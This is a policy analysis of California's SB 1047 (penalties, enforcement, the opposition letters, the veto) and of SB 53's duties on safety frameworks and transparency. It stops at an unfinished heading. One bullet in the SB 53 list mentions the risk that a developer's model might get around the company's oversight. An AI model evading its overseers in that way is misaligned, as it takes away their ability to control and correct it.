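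Earlier drafts based the penalty on the cost of developing the model, excluding labour. The California Legislature switched to computing cost alone in its 5 June text. Computing cost is easier to calculate, because a court needs only the amount of computing power and its market price, and does not have to decide which research projects contributed to the model. But it leaves out other large expenses, such as data.

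### Why the penalty did not follow the damage

The formula did not account for the harm a violation caused, so the maximum penalty could have been far out of proportion to it. Suppose one developer trains a model for $1 billion, and its violation leads to a theft of $200,000. Its maximum penalty is $100 million, or 500 times the loss. Another developer trains a model for $110 million, and its violation enables a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage. Its maximum penalty is $11 million, about half of one percent of the damage.

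This design has advantages. The state could seek a penalty for an imminent danger, before there is any damage to measure. A developer could also calculate its maximum penalty for a single violation in advance. A fixed fine large enough to matter to a company training $100 million models might be trivial to one training $1 billion models, whereas a percentage grows with the company's spending.

Damages were meant to compensate for harm, so unlike the penalty, they depended on the size of the loss. In the cyberattack example, the state could have sought damages for the $2 billion loss as well as the $11 million penalty, if it could prove that the violation caused the loss. But the developer might not have had the money.

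The percentage penalty was a weak deterrent on its own when harm was unlikely. Suppose a company has spent $500 million on computing power for a model, and delaying release for more safety tests would cost it $20 million in sales. Skipping the tests would be a first violation, with a maximum penalty of $50 million, and would carry a 1 percent chance of causing harm. The expected penalty is therefore at most $500,000. A company that weighed only this penalty against the lost sales would delay release only if the chance of harm was above 40 percent. Any other incentive to delay would have had to come from the prospect of damages, bad publicity or an injunction.

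Falling prices would have weakened the penalty further. If the market price of computing power had halved, the maximum penalty for the same training run would have halved too. Once such a run cost $100 million or less, the bill would no longer have covered new models of that size.

### What the state could do before any harm

The attorney general could have sought an injunction against any violation of the bill, even one that had harmed no one. Calvin pointed out that California courts grant injunctions only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury, and considered this standard difficult but possible to meet.

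In the virus example from the previous section, the attorney general would have struggled to prove on launch day that the release posed an imminent risk, so the company would probably have owed no percentage penalty. But the attorney general could have asked a judge to suspend access until the company ran the larger trial. Mass deaths are irreparable, so the two sides would have argued about how likely they were. If the company had ignored the judge's order, it would have been in contempt of court.

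An injunction would have been harder to get for some paperwork violations. If a developer with a harmless model had failed to publish its protocol, the attorney general could have asked a court to order publication, but would have had to explain what irreparable injury the delay might cause. The state could also have asked the court to declare that the developer was breaking the law, which would have settled the legal question without ordering the developer to do anything.

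Even if no harm had occurred, the attorney general could also demand the unredacted protocol and audit report, and seek the whistleblower penalty and the fines on auditors and cluster operators. The cluster operators' main duty was to check the identity and intentions of any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

### How enforcement changed in August 2024

The June text did almost the reverse. Judges could issue injunctions only in response to harm or an imminent risk. The percentage penalty had no such condition, but it would not have applied to violations before 2026. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in June that Wiener had already agreed to restructure enforcement with the Assembly's Judiciary Committee. The main concessions came in August. The Appropriations Committee approved the bill with amendments by 11 votes to 3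 on 15 August, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex, and the Assembly amended the text on 19 and 22 August.

Anthropic had asked for three of these changes in its July letter. It wanted less enforcement before harm occurred, no references to perjury, and no Frontier Model Division, the state office that earlier drafts would have created to oversee developers.

Anthropic proposed that the state should act before any harm occurred in only three situations: when a company failed to write, publish or follow a protocol, when it made materially false statements about the protocol, and when there was an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety. The final bill limited the percentage penalty to actual harm and imminent risk. This was more lenient than Anthropic's proposal in one respect, because a company that never published a protocol would not have owed the penalty unless the omission caused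 harm or an imminent danger. The bill was stricter on injunctions, which remained available for every duty. Anthropic complained in its August letter that this power was "a vector for overreach".

The June draft expressly allowed courts to order developers to delete a model's weights. Anthropic had also objected to such orders, preferring that a developer keep a minimal number of copies under tight security. The final text did not list deletion or shutdown as a remedy, though a judge could presumably still have ordered a shutdown by injunction.

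The bill had required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. As Brookings explained, perjury in California requires a person to wilfully state something they know to be false, so an honest but careless prediction about a model would not have qualified. Y Combinator, a company that funds startups, was therefore wrong to promote the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software.

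The August amendments replaced the certifications with statements of compliance and left only civil penalties for false statements to the authorities, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). Brookings doubted that the change would matter much, because prosecutors rarely charge perjury and convictions are even rarer. The final text also banned false or materially misleading statements about a protocol, but only if they already violated another state law.

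The *Frontier Model Division* would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, issued safety standards and advised the attorney general about possible violations. Anthropic thought the division's mandate was too broad and vague, and that the division would lack experience of building frontier models. Wiener removed it from the bill and gave three of its tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency: updating the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. A Board of Frontier Models, enlarged from five members to nine, would have overseen that work. Under the amended bill, reports would have gone straight to the attorney general, with no specialised office assigned to check them for violations.

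The amendments weakened SB 1047's enforcement before a disaster. A developer could now break most of its duties without risking a large fine, as long as nothing went wrong and no danger was imminent. But the duties remained mandatory, and injunctions, damages and penalties for actual harm all survived. Critics in Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, therefore overstated the change when they wrote that industry pressure had forced Wiener to "effectively erase SB 1047's enforcement mechanisms".

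### Contracts and company structures

Two clauses were meant to stop developers from passing their liability to someone else. The first would have voided any contract term that made customers pay penalties or damages the developer owed under the bill as a condition of using its model. It would also have voided terms that made customers waive that liability, including standard terms that every user has to accept. The clause does not seem to have ruled out insurance, since an insurer takes on liability in exchange for a premium, not access to a model.

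The second dealt with companies that split themselves up to protect their money. Suppose a wealthy company trains and releases its models through a subsidiary with almost no assets. If the subsidiary owes $100 million, the state would normally have trouble collecting from the parent, because the law treats the two as separate. SB 1047 required judges to disregard that separation, as far as the law allowed, and make the related companies *jointly and severally liable*, so the state could collect the full amount from any of them.

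The state would first have had to prove that the companies had purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to limit or avoid liability, and that the state would be unable to recover what it was owed as a result. This test would not have covered a parent that had created the subsidiary for ordinary tax reasons. The June draft did not require the companies' structure to be the reason the state could not recover, so the final version was somewhat harder to use.

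### Victims and whistleblowers

SB 1047 did not create a general private right of action, so someone injured by a model could not have sued under the bill itself.

Employees had a limited right to go to court. They could ask a judge for a temporary or preliminary injunction if a developer harmed them by violating the bill's whistleblower protections. A developer could not stop employees from giving information to the attorney general or the state Labor Commissioner, or retaliate against them for doing so, if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking its safety duties or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground applied even if the model was too small for the law to cover and the company had broken no law.

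The bill counted corporate officers as employees, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. Developers also had to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints, which required only a good-faith belief, and give the person who complained monthly updates. They had to share these complaints at least quarterly with directors and officers who were not implicated in them.

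Anthropic wanted to protect employees only when they reported false statements or failures to follow a protocol. It worried that broader rules would let employees leak trade secrets over matters barely related to catastrophic risk, and that the rules for contractors might apply even to food vendors. The August amendments let contractors use the developer's internal reporting channel instead of creating their own, but otherwise left the protections broad. With no Frontier Model Division to examine developers' reports, the attorney general would have depended more on employees to report a violation before it hurt anyone.

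## Why was SB 1047 opposed, and why was it vetoed?

The state Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). The organised opposition came from outside the legislature, from AI companies, investors, business groups, makers of open models and eight Democratic members of Congress from California. They wrote to Wiener and Newsom throughout the summer of 2024, and Wiener answered several of the letters point by point.

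Wiener rewrote much of the bill in mid-August, so these letters respond to different drafts. Meta, which develops the Llama models, wrote to him in June. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote on 2 August, US Representative Zoe Lofgren (2024) on 7 August, and Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that promote open AI, on 8 August. These earlier letters criticised drafts that demanded "reasonable assurance" of safety, required certifications under penalty of perjury and created a Frontier Model Division. OpenAI (2024), the developer of ChatGPT, wrote on 21 August, and the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote with 13 other associations on 6 September, after the standard had changed to reasonable care.

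Google also sent Wiener a letter of concern, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint.

### The bill's supporters

Academics disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research led to modern AI, had endorsed it by 1 July (Wiener, 2024, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*). Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, opposed it.

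Some current and former employees of frontier AI developers were worried too. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its June analysis with their public statement, which warned of risks as extreme as human extinction. The warning was general, so it supported the bill's premise rather than its specific wording. It may still have affected the text. Shortly afterwards the committee recommended stronger whistleblower protections, and Wiener's bill gained them, as LAist reported.

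Anthropic moved from conditional opposition to cautious approval. In its August letter, it said that companies like itself could feasibly comply and warned that serious misuse of AI might be only one to three years away. It also criticised the bill's supporters, saying they had realised too late how much opposition burdensome or illogical rules would provoke. But Anthropic did not want a law that only required companies to publish their safety plans. It argued that companies could then publish weak plans and face nothing worse than public disapproval, so it also wanted a stronger incentive, such as liability for catastrophes.

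### Vagueness in a young field

Meta argued that there was no broad agreement on how to make AI safe. Courts rely on such agreement when they judge, for example, whether a driver was careless to ignore squealing brakes. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, objected to "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and wrote that there were no benchmarks for the tests the bill called for, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Lofgren said that developers had no standardised way to confirm whether a system could cause a critical harm. She also complained that the bill made companies follow guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had not yet written.

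In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) replied on 11 August that NIST had just published a detailed draft on the misuse of powerful models. The largest developers had also promised the White House, and governments at a summit in Seoul, that they would carry out similar tests. He argued that legislators would never legislate if they waited until the standards were completely clear. Lofgren had also overstated the role of the guidance, at least under the final text, which required developers only to consider it.

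Two early letters focused on the phrase "reasonable assurance". Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the draft's only definition was that it did not mean full or practical certainty. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face asked Wiener for a fuller definition, and doubted that a developer acting in good faith could identify sufficient tests, especially for modified copies of its model. The August amendments removed the phrase and the duty to specify sufficient tests in advance, so these objections no longer applied in their original form.

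The California Chamber of Commerce then made the same complaint about reasonable care. It asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not rule out that someone would someday use it to cause a critical harm. It could, because reasonable care has never meant removing every risk. Wiener had already written in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (May 2024) that developers would have to mitigate catastrophic risks, not eliminate them. The Chamber also complained that "critical harm" was broad enough to include automated phishing, but a phishing campaign would have counted only if it caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

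A better version of the Chamber's question is how much remaining risk a developer could reasonably accept. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 10,000 people and a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing one person both amount to 0.01 expected deaths, but courts have long experience with the second kind of risk and very little with the first. The bill listed the evidence a judge should consider but did not specify how much risk was acceptable.

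Wiener's main reply was that existing law was even vaguer. He argued that California's Civil Code already required every developer to take reasonable care, and that SB 1047 at least explained what that involved for a frontier model. This is a good answer to a developer worried about being sued after a disaster, since that developer would face the vaguer standard anyway. It is a weaker answer to a developer worried about an injunction before any harm, because the bill would have created that new way to enforce a vague standard.

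More industry practice existed than Meta suggested. By July, Anthropic could name four developers with policies for managing catastrophic risk, including itself, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 16 companies had committed in May to publish one. A court would have had policies to compare, but the companies had written these themselves, and most were less than a year old.

### Responsibility for what other people do

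The person who causes a catastrophe with a general-purpose model will often not be its developer. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face thought it unfair to hold the developer responsible for what that person does. They wrote that the maker of a word processor cannot give assurance that nobody will use it to write a ransom note.

The comparison with a word processor does not apply very well to SB 1047, because a ransom note is not a critical harm and a kidnapper could write one by hand. Wiener wrote in May that he was concerned with marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. The final bill reflected this with a test of whether the model had caused or "materially enabled" the harm. Anthropic answered that developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, whereas the maker of an ordinary tool has no such option.

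The California Chamber of Commerce compared SB 1047 to holding an engine designer "automatically liable" for any dangerous vehicle that somebody else builds around the engine, even if the engine has no defect. It argued that a stranger could similarly fine-tune a model, perhaps years after its release, on data about chemical or nuclear weapons that the original developer had deliberately left out.

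The Chamber was wrong that liability would have been automatic. Under the duty of care, the state would have had to prove that the developer was careless, and Wiener wrote that he had personally rejected automatic liability. But the Chamber was right that developers would have had to consider strangers' modifications, because the protocol's tests had to account for fine-tuning. The developer's liability in the Chamber's example would probably have depended on whether several other models could have used the stranger's data equally well, or only this one was capable enough to turn the data into a working weapon.

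Some opponents exaggerated the duty much more. Andreessen Horowitz claimed that developers would have to prove that nobody could use their models for any of the listed hazardous purposes. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, called this false because the draft said that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty. Notion, a software company that supported the bill, gave a similar reply to the claim that developers had to predict every use of their models.

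### Open-weight models

The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its weights, and anyone can then download, run and modify it. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explained that many startups depend on such models because they cannot afford to train their own. Critics worried that companies like Meta would stop publishing weights if doing so exposed them to more liability.

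Lofgren called this the natural response to the bill. According to CalChamber (2024), the Chamber's news service, Li predicted a "death knell" for academic AI because universities train students on open models. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), written in June against a draft that still contained the limited duty exemption, described the bill as gradually phasing out open-source AI near the frontier.

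Some of the opposition concerned the shutdown requirement, which critics called a kill switch. Developers cannot shut down copies of a model on other people's computers, so requiring them to do so would have effectively banned publishing model weights. Wiener said he had never intended this and that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the draft set this limit only for derivatives, and that developers had to be able to shut down every copy of the original model. The final text resolved the dispute in Wiener's favour by covering only copies under the developer's control.

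The liability problem was harder to fix by amendment. A developer that has published a model's weights can't repair a faulty filter or cut off a suspicious customer, as it could if it sold access to the model on its own servers, and users can remove the safeguards. SB 1047 required developers to consider that kind of modification before release. If tests had shown that a model could give serious help with a biological weapon, its developer would have struggled to show that publishing the weights was reasonable.

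The bill would therefore have discouraged developers from openly releasing dangerous models, but not harmless ones. Wiener thought this was appropriate, and wrote in May that even the next generation of frontier models would probably not have the hazardous capabilities in question. Lofgren accepted that the danger might one day justify such a precaution. For now, she preferred the advice of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that had just recommended monitoring open models instead of restricting them.

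Lofgren still opposed the bill after the August amendments. On 19 August Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), both California Democrats in Congress, wrote to the speaker of the state Assembly. They praised the amendments but expected the bill to push developers towards closed models even so. They also doubted that it would stop anyone, because a developer in another state could publish a model and Californians could download it. Wiener answered this kind of argument by saying that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the draft contained no such condition.

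### Did the bill add liability?

Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz contradicted each other about this. In May, Wiener wrote that anyone harmed by an AI model of any size could already sue its developer under negligence law. In July, he called the liability under SB 1047 "profoundly smaller and more narrow" than existing liability. He wrote that only the attorney general could sue under the bill, and only over the largest models, if the developer failed to test its model or reduce its risks and a catastrophe followed.

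The bill did not include the last condition. Under the June text, the state could seek the percentage penalty even if the violation had hurt nobody.

Andreessen Horowitz argued that Wiener had exaggerated the existing liability and understated the new liability under SB 1047. Software companies usually have contracts with their users, and California courts often bar negligence claims for purely financial losses where a contract governs the relationship. SB 1047 would have added protocols, audits, penalties and shutdown orders that ordinary negligence law does not contain.

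The point about contracts has little to do with the disasters the bill mainly addressed. People poisoned in a chemical attack have no contract with the developer of the model the attacker used, and their losses are not purely financial. The argument works better for a business customer that loses money in a cyberattack. The firm was plainly right, however, about the new duties and remedies.

The dispute was also about what it means to "clarify" the law. Wiener described this area of law as new and unsettled. Suppose a developer carelessly releases a model and a criminal uses it to do $1 billion of damage. Suppose also that lawyers think there is a 40 percent chance that a court applying ordinary negligence law would hold the developer responsible for the criminal's act. If the victims can prove everything else, the developer can expect to pay $400 million on average. A statute that settles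 the question against developers raises that figure to $1 billion, which leaves the developer $600 million worse off even if the statute only clarified the law.

Anthropic favoured this result and was more candid about it, describing the bill in July as "strengthening and clarifying" tort law, the part of civil law that includes negligence.

The California Chamber of Commerce claimed that the final bill imposed liability "regardless of culpability". The claim was wrong about the duty of care but partly true of the ban on release and of strict duties such as publishing a protocol.

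Wiener was mostly right about compensation after a disaster, because the bill built on an existing duty and gave injured people no new right to sue. But his opponents were right that the bill would have given the state new powers, and a developer's lawyers would have cared about both issues.

### Acting before anyone is hurt

Opponents also objected to those powers in principle. In late August, the technology trade association NetChoice and allies from across the political spectrum published the *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024). The letter acknowledged the recent amendments but argued that the bill was still fundamentally flawed because it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Andreessen Horowitz had made a similar argument from American legal tradition, in which regulation of technology usually begins when a product reaches consumers. Even the manufacturer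 of a defective product, who can be liable without having been careless, becomes liable only after selling or distributing it.

The investors also objected to the annual certifications, which would have required executives to estimate the size of future harms under penalty of perjury. They expected lawyers to tell executives to protect themselves by listing every conceivable danger, making the documents long and uninformative. In August, statements of compliance replaced the certifications, but they still had to include an assessment of these risks, so the same concern applied.

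Wiener replied that the bill mostly turned the large developers' existing promises into law. Without a law, he argued, they could abandon those promises when their leadership changed or competition increased. He also pointed out that the bill was less intrusive than a licensing system, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended to Congress in 2023.

The August limits on penalties before harm were enough for Anthropic to tolerate the bill, but not for NetChoice or the Chamber.

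### California or Congress

OpenAI's letter was almost entirely about who should regulate. OpenAI argued that biological and nuclear threats are national security matters, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and weaken the United States against China. It also feared that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. It said states could still regulate subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

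Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". This was slightly unfair, because OpenAI objected to giving enforcement to the attorney general and a state board. But OpenAI did not discuss the care standard, the penalties or the audits.

On 15 August, eight members of Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him: Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They saw "very little public safety benefit" in it, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called this a rare move. The eight wrote before the Assembly's Appropriations Committee approved the amended bill,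 but Lofgren and Eshoo repeated the main arguments against the new version. They said they had often defended California's right to make its own rules, for example on privacy and air pollution, but believed the national interest was too great this time.

Supporters thought it absurd to wait for Congress. Wiener wrote that, apart from the law against TikTok, Congress had not passed major technology legislation since computers used floppy disks. Sunny Gandhi replied to the House Democrats in *Setting the Record Straight*, written for Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored the bill. Gandhi found it surprising that members of a gridlocked Congress would obstruct a state. Anthropic agreed that federal law might be better in theory but did not expect Congress to act in time.

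Andreessen Horowitz also argued that SB 1047 would violate the Constitution's Commerce Clause because it would burden trade between the states far more than it would benefit California. Because the bill was vetoed, no court ruled on this argument.

### Whether the danger was real

Lofgren wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, but ample evidence of discrimination, misinformation and sexual deepfakes. NetChoice called the harms targeted by the bill theoretical. After the amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo proposed instead to prevent biological and chemical attacks by controlling the physical equipment and materials an attacker would need.

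Wiener replied that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified weapons as a potential threat from their models. He quoted the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, who expected that AI models would soon be able to create new pathogens and warned that there was no defence against them. Wiener also denied that SB 1047 distracted the legislature from present harms, listing nine other California bills on subjects such as deepfakes, election advertising and automated decisions.

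Neither side claimed that existing models could cause the harms in the bill. In May, Wiener wrote that they could not and that perhaps no model ever would, in which case developers would have little to do beyond testing. The two sides disagreed about what to do while the evidence was incomplete. Lofgren wanted the evidence first, while Wiener wanted developers to start looking for it and to take precautions only if they found it.

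Controlling laboratory equipment would have been useful whether or not SB 1047 became law, but it would have done nothing to stop cyberattacks, which require only a computer.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to how the bill selected models and argued that it neglected how people use them and lacked an empirical basis.

Newsom first addressed the thresholds, writing that the key question was whether to regulate models according to the cost and computing power needed to develop them or according to their actual risks. He argued that SB 1047 could give the public a "false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous.

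The California Chamber of Commerce had told him the same thing three weeks earlier. It argued that equating size with risk made the bill both too broad and too narrow, since developers could still build cheap but dangerous models unchecked. The International Center for Law & Economics coalition letter had made a related point in June. Because computing gets cheaper so quickly, one company could train a model above the cost threshold, and a competitor could train a similar one six months later without being regulated.

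SB 1047 would not have covered a small model trained on data about viruses, even though such a model could be more dangerous than a huge one trained mainly to write software. But contrary to Newsom's description, the bill used both size and risk. Size determined which developers had to test their models, and the models' actual risks determined what those developers had to do next. Wiener had defended the computing threshold as a clear way to spare models known to be harmless. The danger from small models is also a reason to cover more models rather than none.

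Andreessen Horowitz had made the opposite criticism of the thresholds, predicting that they would soon cover startups. As evidence, it cited three existing models whose training had exceeded the bill's lower computing threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. But that threshold applied to the computing power used to *fine-tune* a covered model, not the power used to train a model from scratch, which the firm had counted.

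Newsom also complained that SB 1047 did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He said it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. His complaint resembles the demand from NetChoice and the Chamber to regulate uses instead of development, but he did not suggest that only the people who misuse a model should be liable.

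The complaint makes sense for some dangers. A model that helps choose hospital patients or job applicants deserves more scrutiny than one that writes birthday messages for a florist. It makes less sense for the harms in SB 1047, because a person planning a biological attack could use the same general-purpose chatbot as the florist, and checking where the developer had deployed the model would not reveal the danger.

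Finally, Newsom wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, presumably meaning a study of what models can do and how fast they are improving. He mentioned the US AI Safety Institute, which was writing guidance on national security risks, and his own agencies' studies of threats to infrastructure. Lofgren had raised the same objection, and Newsom's message repeats her phrase in support of rules to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, rejected the objection on the day of the veto in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The bill would itself have produced some of the missing evidence. Anthropic had told Newsom that one of the bill's main benefits was pushing companies to invest in the science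 of AI safety.

Newsom did not simply adopt his correspondents' arguments, as a comparison with the main objections makes clear.

| Objection to SB 1047 | Newsom's position |
|---|---|
| Size and cost are poor measures of danger | Agreed; this was the first reason he gave |
| The law should look at uses, not development | Partly agreed; he wanted it to consider where a system is deployed |
| The science is too immature | Agreed that the bill lacked an empirical basis |
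| The bill would harm innovation | Mentioned it as a possible cost |
| There is no real problem to solve | Disagreed |
| Only Congress should act | Disagreed; a California-only approach "may well be warranted" |
| The state should wait for actual harm | Disagreed; he wanted "proactive guardrails" |
| "Reasonable care" is too vague | Did not mention it |
| Developers would answer for other people's misuse | Did not mention it |
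| Open-weight release would become too risky | Did not mention it |

Newsom was closer to Wiener than to the Chamber on three points (seventh row). He wrote that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors must face severe consequences.

Newsom did not criticise the care standard. The words "reasonable care", "unreasonable risk", "negligence" and "liability" do not appear in his veto message. He did write that consequences for bad actors must be "clear and enforceable", which might hint at the complaint about vagueness, but he did not say that the consequences in SB 1047 were unclear. All of his stated objections would have applied equally to a bill with the same thresholds and a different standard of fault, so the veto does not show that he rejected the duty of reasonable care.

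### Pressure on the governor

Newsom may also have had reasons he did not state. Roll Call wrote that he vetoed the bill at the urging of varied critics, including Google, Mozilla and the eight Democrats, and that the investor Marc Andreessen thanked him afterwards. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House, had called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed", which the Chamber quoted in its request for a veto. The Los Angeles Times headlined its report *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

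These reports show that powerful people asked for a veto and welcomed it, but not that their requests caused it. The phrase Newsom shared with Lofgren suggests that he or his staff had read her letter or talked to people who used the same language, but reading such letters is a normal part of a governor's job. Newsom had also expressed similar doubts before most of the letters arrived. At a symposium in Berkeley earlier that year, he warned that over-regulating AI could put California in a "perilous position", and the Chamber quoted this back to him in September.

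The sponsors complained that Newsom had offered no input while the legislature was still working on the bill. The complaint is reasonable, because Wiener had spent months amending the bill for other critics and might have changed the thresholds too. But Newsom could have stayed silent whether he sincerely disliked the thresholds or wanted to avoid a fight with the industry, so his silence is consistent with either explanation for the veto.

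Reactions to the veto split along the same lines as the debate over the bill. Calvin called it a dangerous gamble with the public's safety in a statement published by the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Lofgren congratulated Newsom in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), and repeated that AI rules should rest on empirical data and come from the federal government. Newsom had agreed about the empirical data, but not that the rules should come from the federal government. On the day of the veto, he signed a law expanding the state's assessment of AI threats to critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). He also promised to work with the legislature on a replacement, and turned to outside experts for the evidence he had found missing.

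## What counts as a violation under SB 53?

SB 53 lets the state penalise a large developer for four violations: not publishing or sending a required document, making a false or misleading statement, not reporting a serious incident, and not following its own safety framework. Releasing a dangerous model is not on the list. This approach grew out of advice from experts Newsom consulted after vetoing SB 1047.

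### The working group's report

Newsom asked three people to lead the group: Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) neither supported nor opposed any particular bill. It set out eight principles for legislators, which did not include a duty of care.

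The group began with what an international scientific report had called the "evidence dilemma". Rules based on weak evidence may prove useless, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared. The group therefore favoured rules that would produce evidence, such as a requirement to report harmful events.

Newsom had asked for an empirical basis, which the group interpreted broadly to include simulations, historical comparisons and reasoned prediction. It pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive damage. On this point the group was closer to Wiener than to the critics who wanted demonstrated harm first. Developers' own test results had also become more worrying since the veto. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

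The group called its approach "trust but verify". It argued that the law should draw on developers' expertise, because they know the most about their models, but that outsiders should check their claims. It based the need for checking partly on history. Tobacco companies had suppressed independent research, and energy companies had documented the risks of climate change internally. Bommasani and colleagues did not accuse AI companies of the same motives. They recommended public disclosure, third-party evaluations, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful events.

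At that time SB 53 was a smaller bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and the state Senate had passed it 37 to 0. On 9 July Senator Scott Wiener's office announced, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that he was rebuilding it around the group's recommendations. The final law kept disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection but dropped mandatory checks by outsiders.

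### What developers must publish

According to the enacted text in AGORA's database, a large developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a *frontier AI framework*, SB 53's name for a safety framework. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects. Three are administrative: using national and international standards, updating the framework, and making sure that staff carry it out. The other seven concern the risks more directly:

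- the thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- the safeguards the developer applies when a model might reach them;
- how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- its use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- the security of unreleased model weights;
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
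- the risks of using its own models internally, including that a model might get around the company's oversight.

SB 53 does not set any of the thresholds or require any particular safeguard.

A developer must also publish a *transparency report* whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can put all of this in the system card, the technical description that many companies already publish with a model.

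A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choice. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but they must explain each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

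### The four punishable failures

The penalty section lists the failures separately, and they differ in what the state has to prove.

| Failure by a large developer | State of mind the state must prove |
|---|---|
| Not publishing or sending a compliant document | None |
| Making a materially false or misleading statement | Not knowledge, but a statement that was both honest and reasonable is exempt |
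| Not reporting a critical safety incident | None, but the deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident |
| Not following its own framework | None, unless the framework's wording introduces one |

The word "compliant" in the first row means that a company that publishes its framework on time still commits a violation if the framework leaves out one of the ten subjects. This is true even if the omission was an oversight and the company's models are harmless.

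The standard in the fourth row depends on what the developer wrote in its framework. If the developer promised at least 30 days of testing, 29 days is a violation, however good the reason. If it promised "reasonable testing", it chose a negligence standard for itself, and the state has to show that the testing was unreasonable.

The penalty section omits a few duties. For example, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year and keep unredacted copies of its documents for five years, but neither duty is listed. Skipping the annual review would become punishable if the developer promised one in its framework.

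### The exception for honest and reasonable statements

Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about whether it is following its framework. Neither ban applies to a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

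The exception applies only if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable. Suppose a company announces that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, and an outside researcher later shows that it can. The exception protects the company if it believed the claim after competent testing. If it believed the claim but nobody had read the test results, it acted in good faith but not reasonably, so the exception does not apply. Nor does it apply if executives privately doubted a claim that looked reasonable from outside. The state therefore does not have to prove that the company lied, because a careless false statement is also a violation. The text does not specify which side has to prove that a statement was honest and reasonable.

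This exception applies only to "this subdivision", the part of the law that bans misleading statements. The duty to follow the framework is in a different subdivision, so the exception does not cover it. The penalty section also lists failure to follow the framework separately, with no exception.

One incident could therefore involve both rules. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to encrypt all unreleased model weights, but an engineer forgets to encrypt one copy. A competent internal check misses the mistake, and the developer then states that it is following its framework. The false statement is probably exempt, but the missing encryption is still a violation.

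There is some logic to treating a statement about catastrophic risk differently from a promise such as encrypting files. The statement is often a prediction, which an honest expert can get wrong. A company largely controls whether it encrypts its files, and it chose to promise that it would.

### Which incidents developers must report

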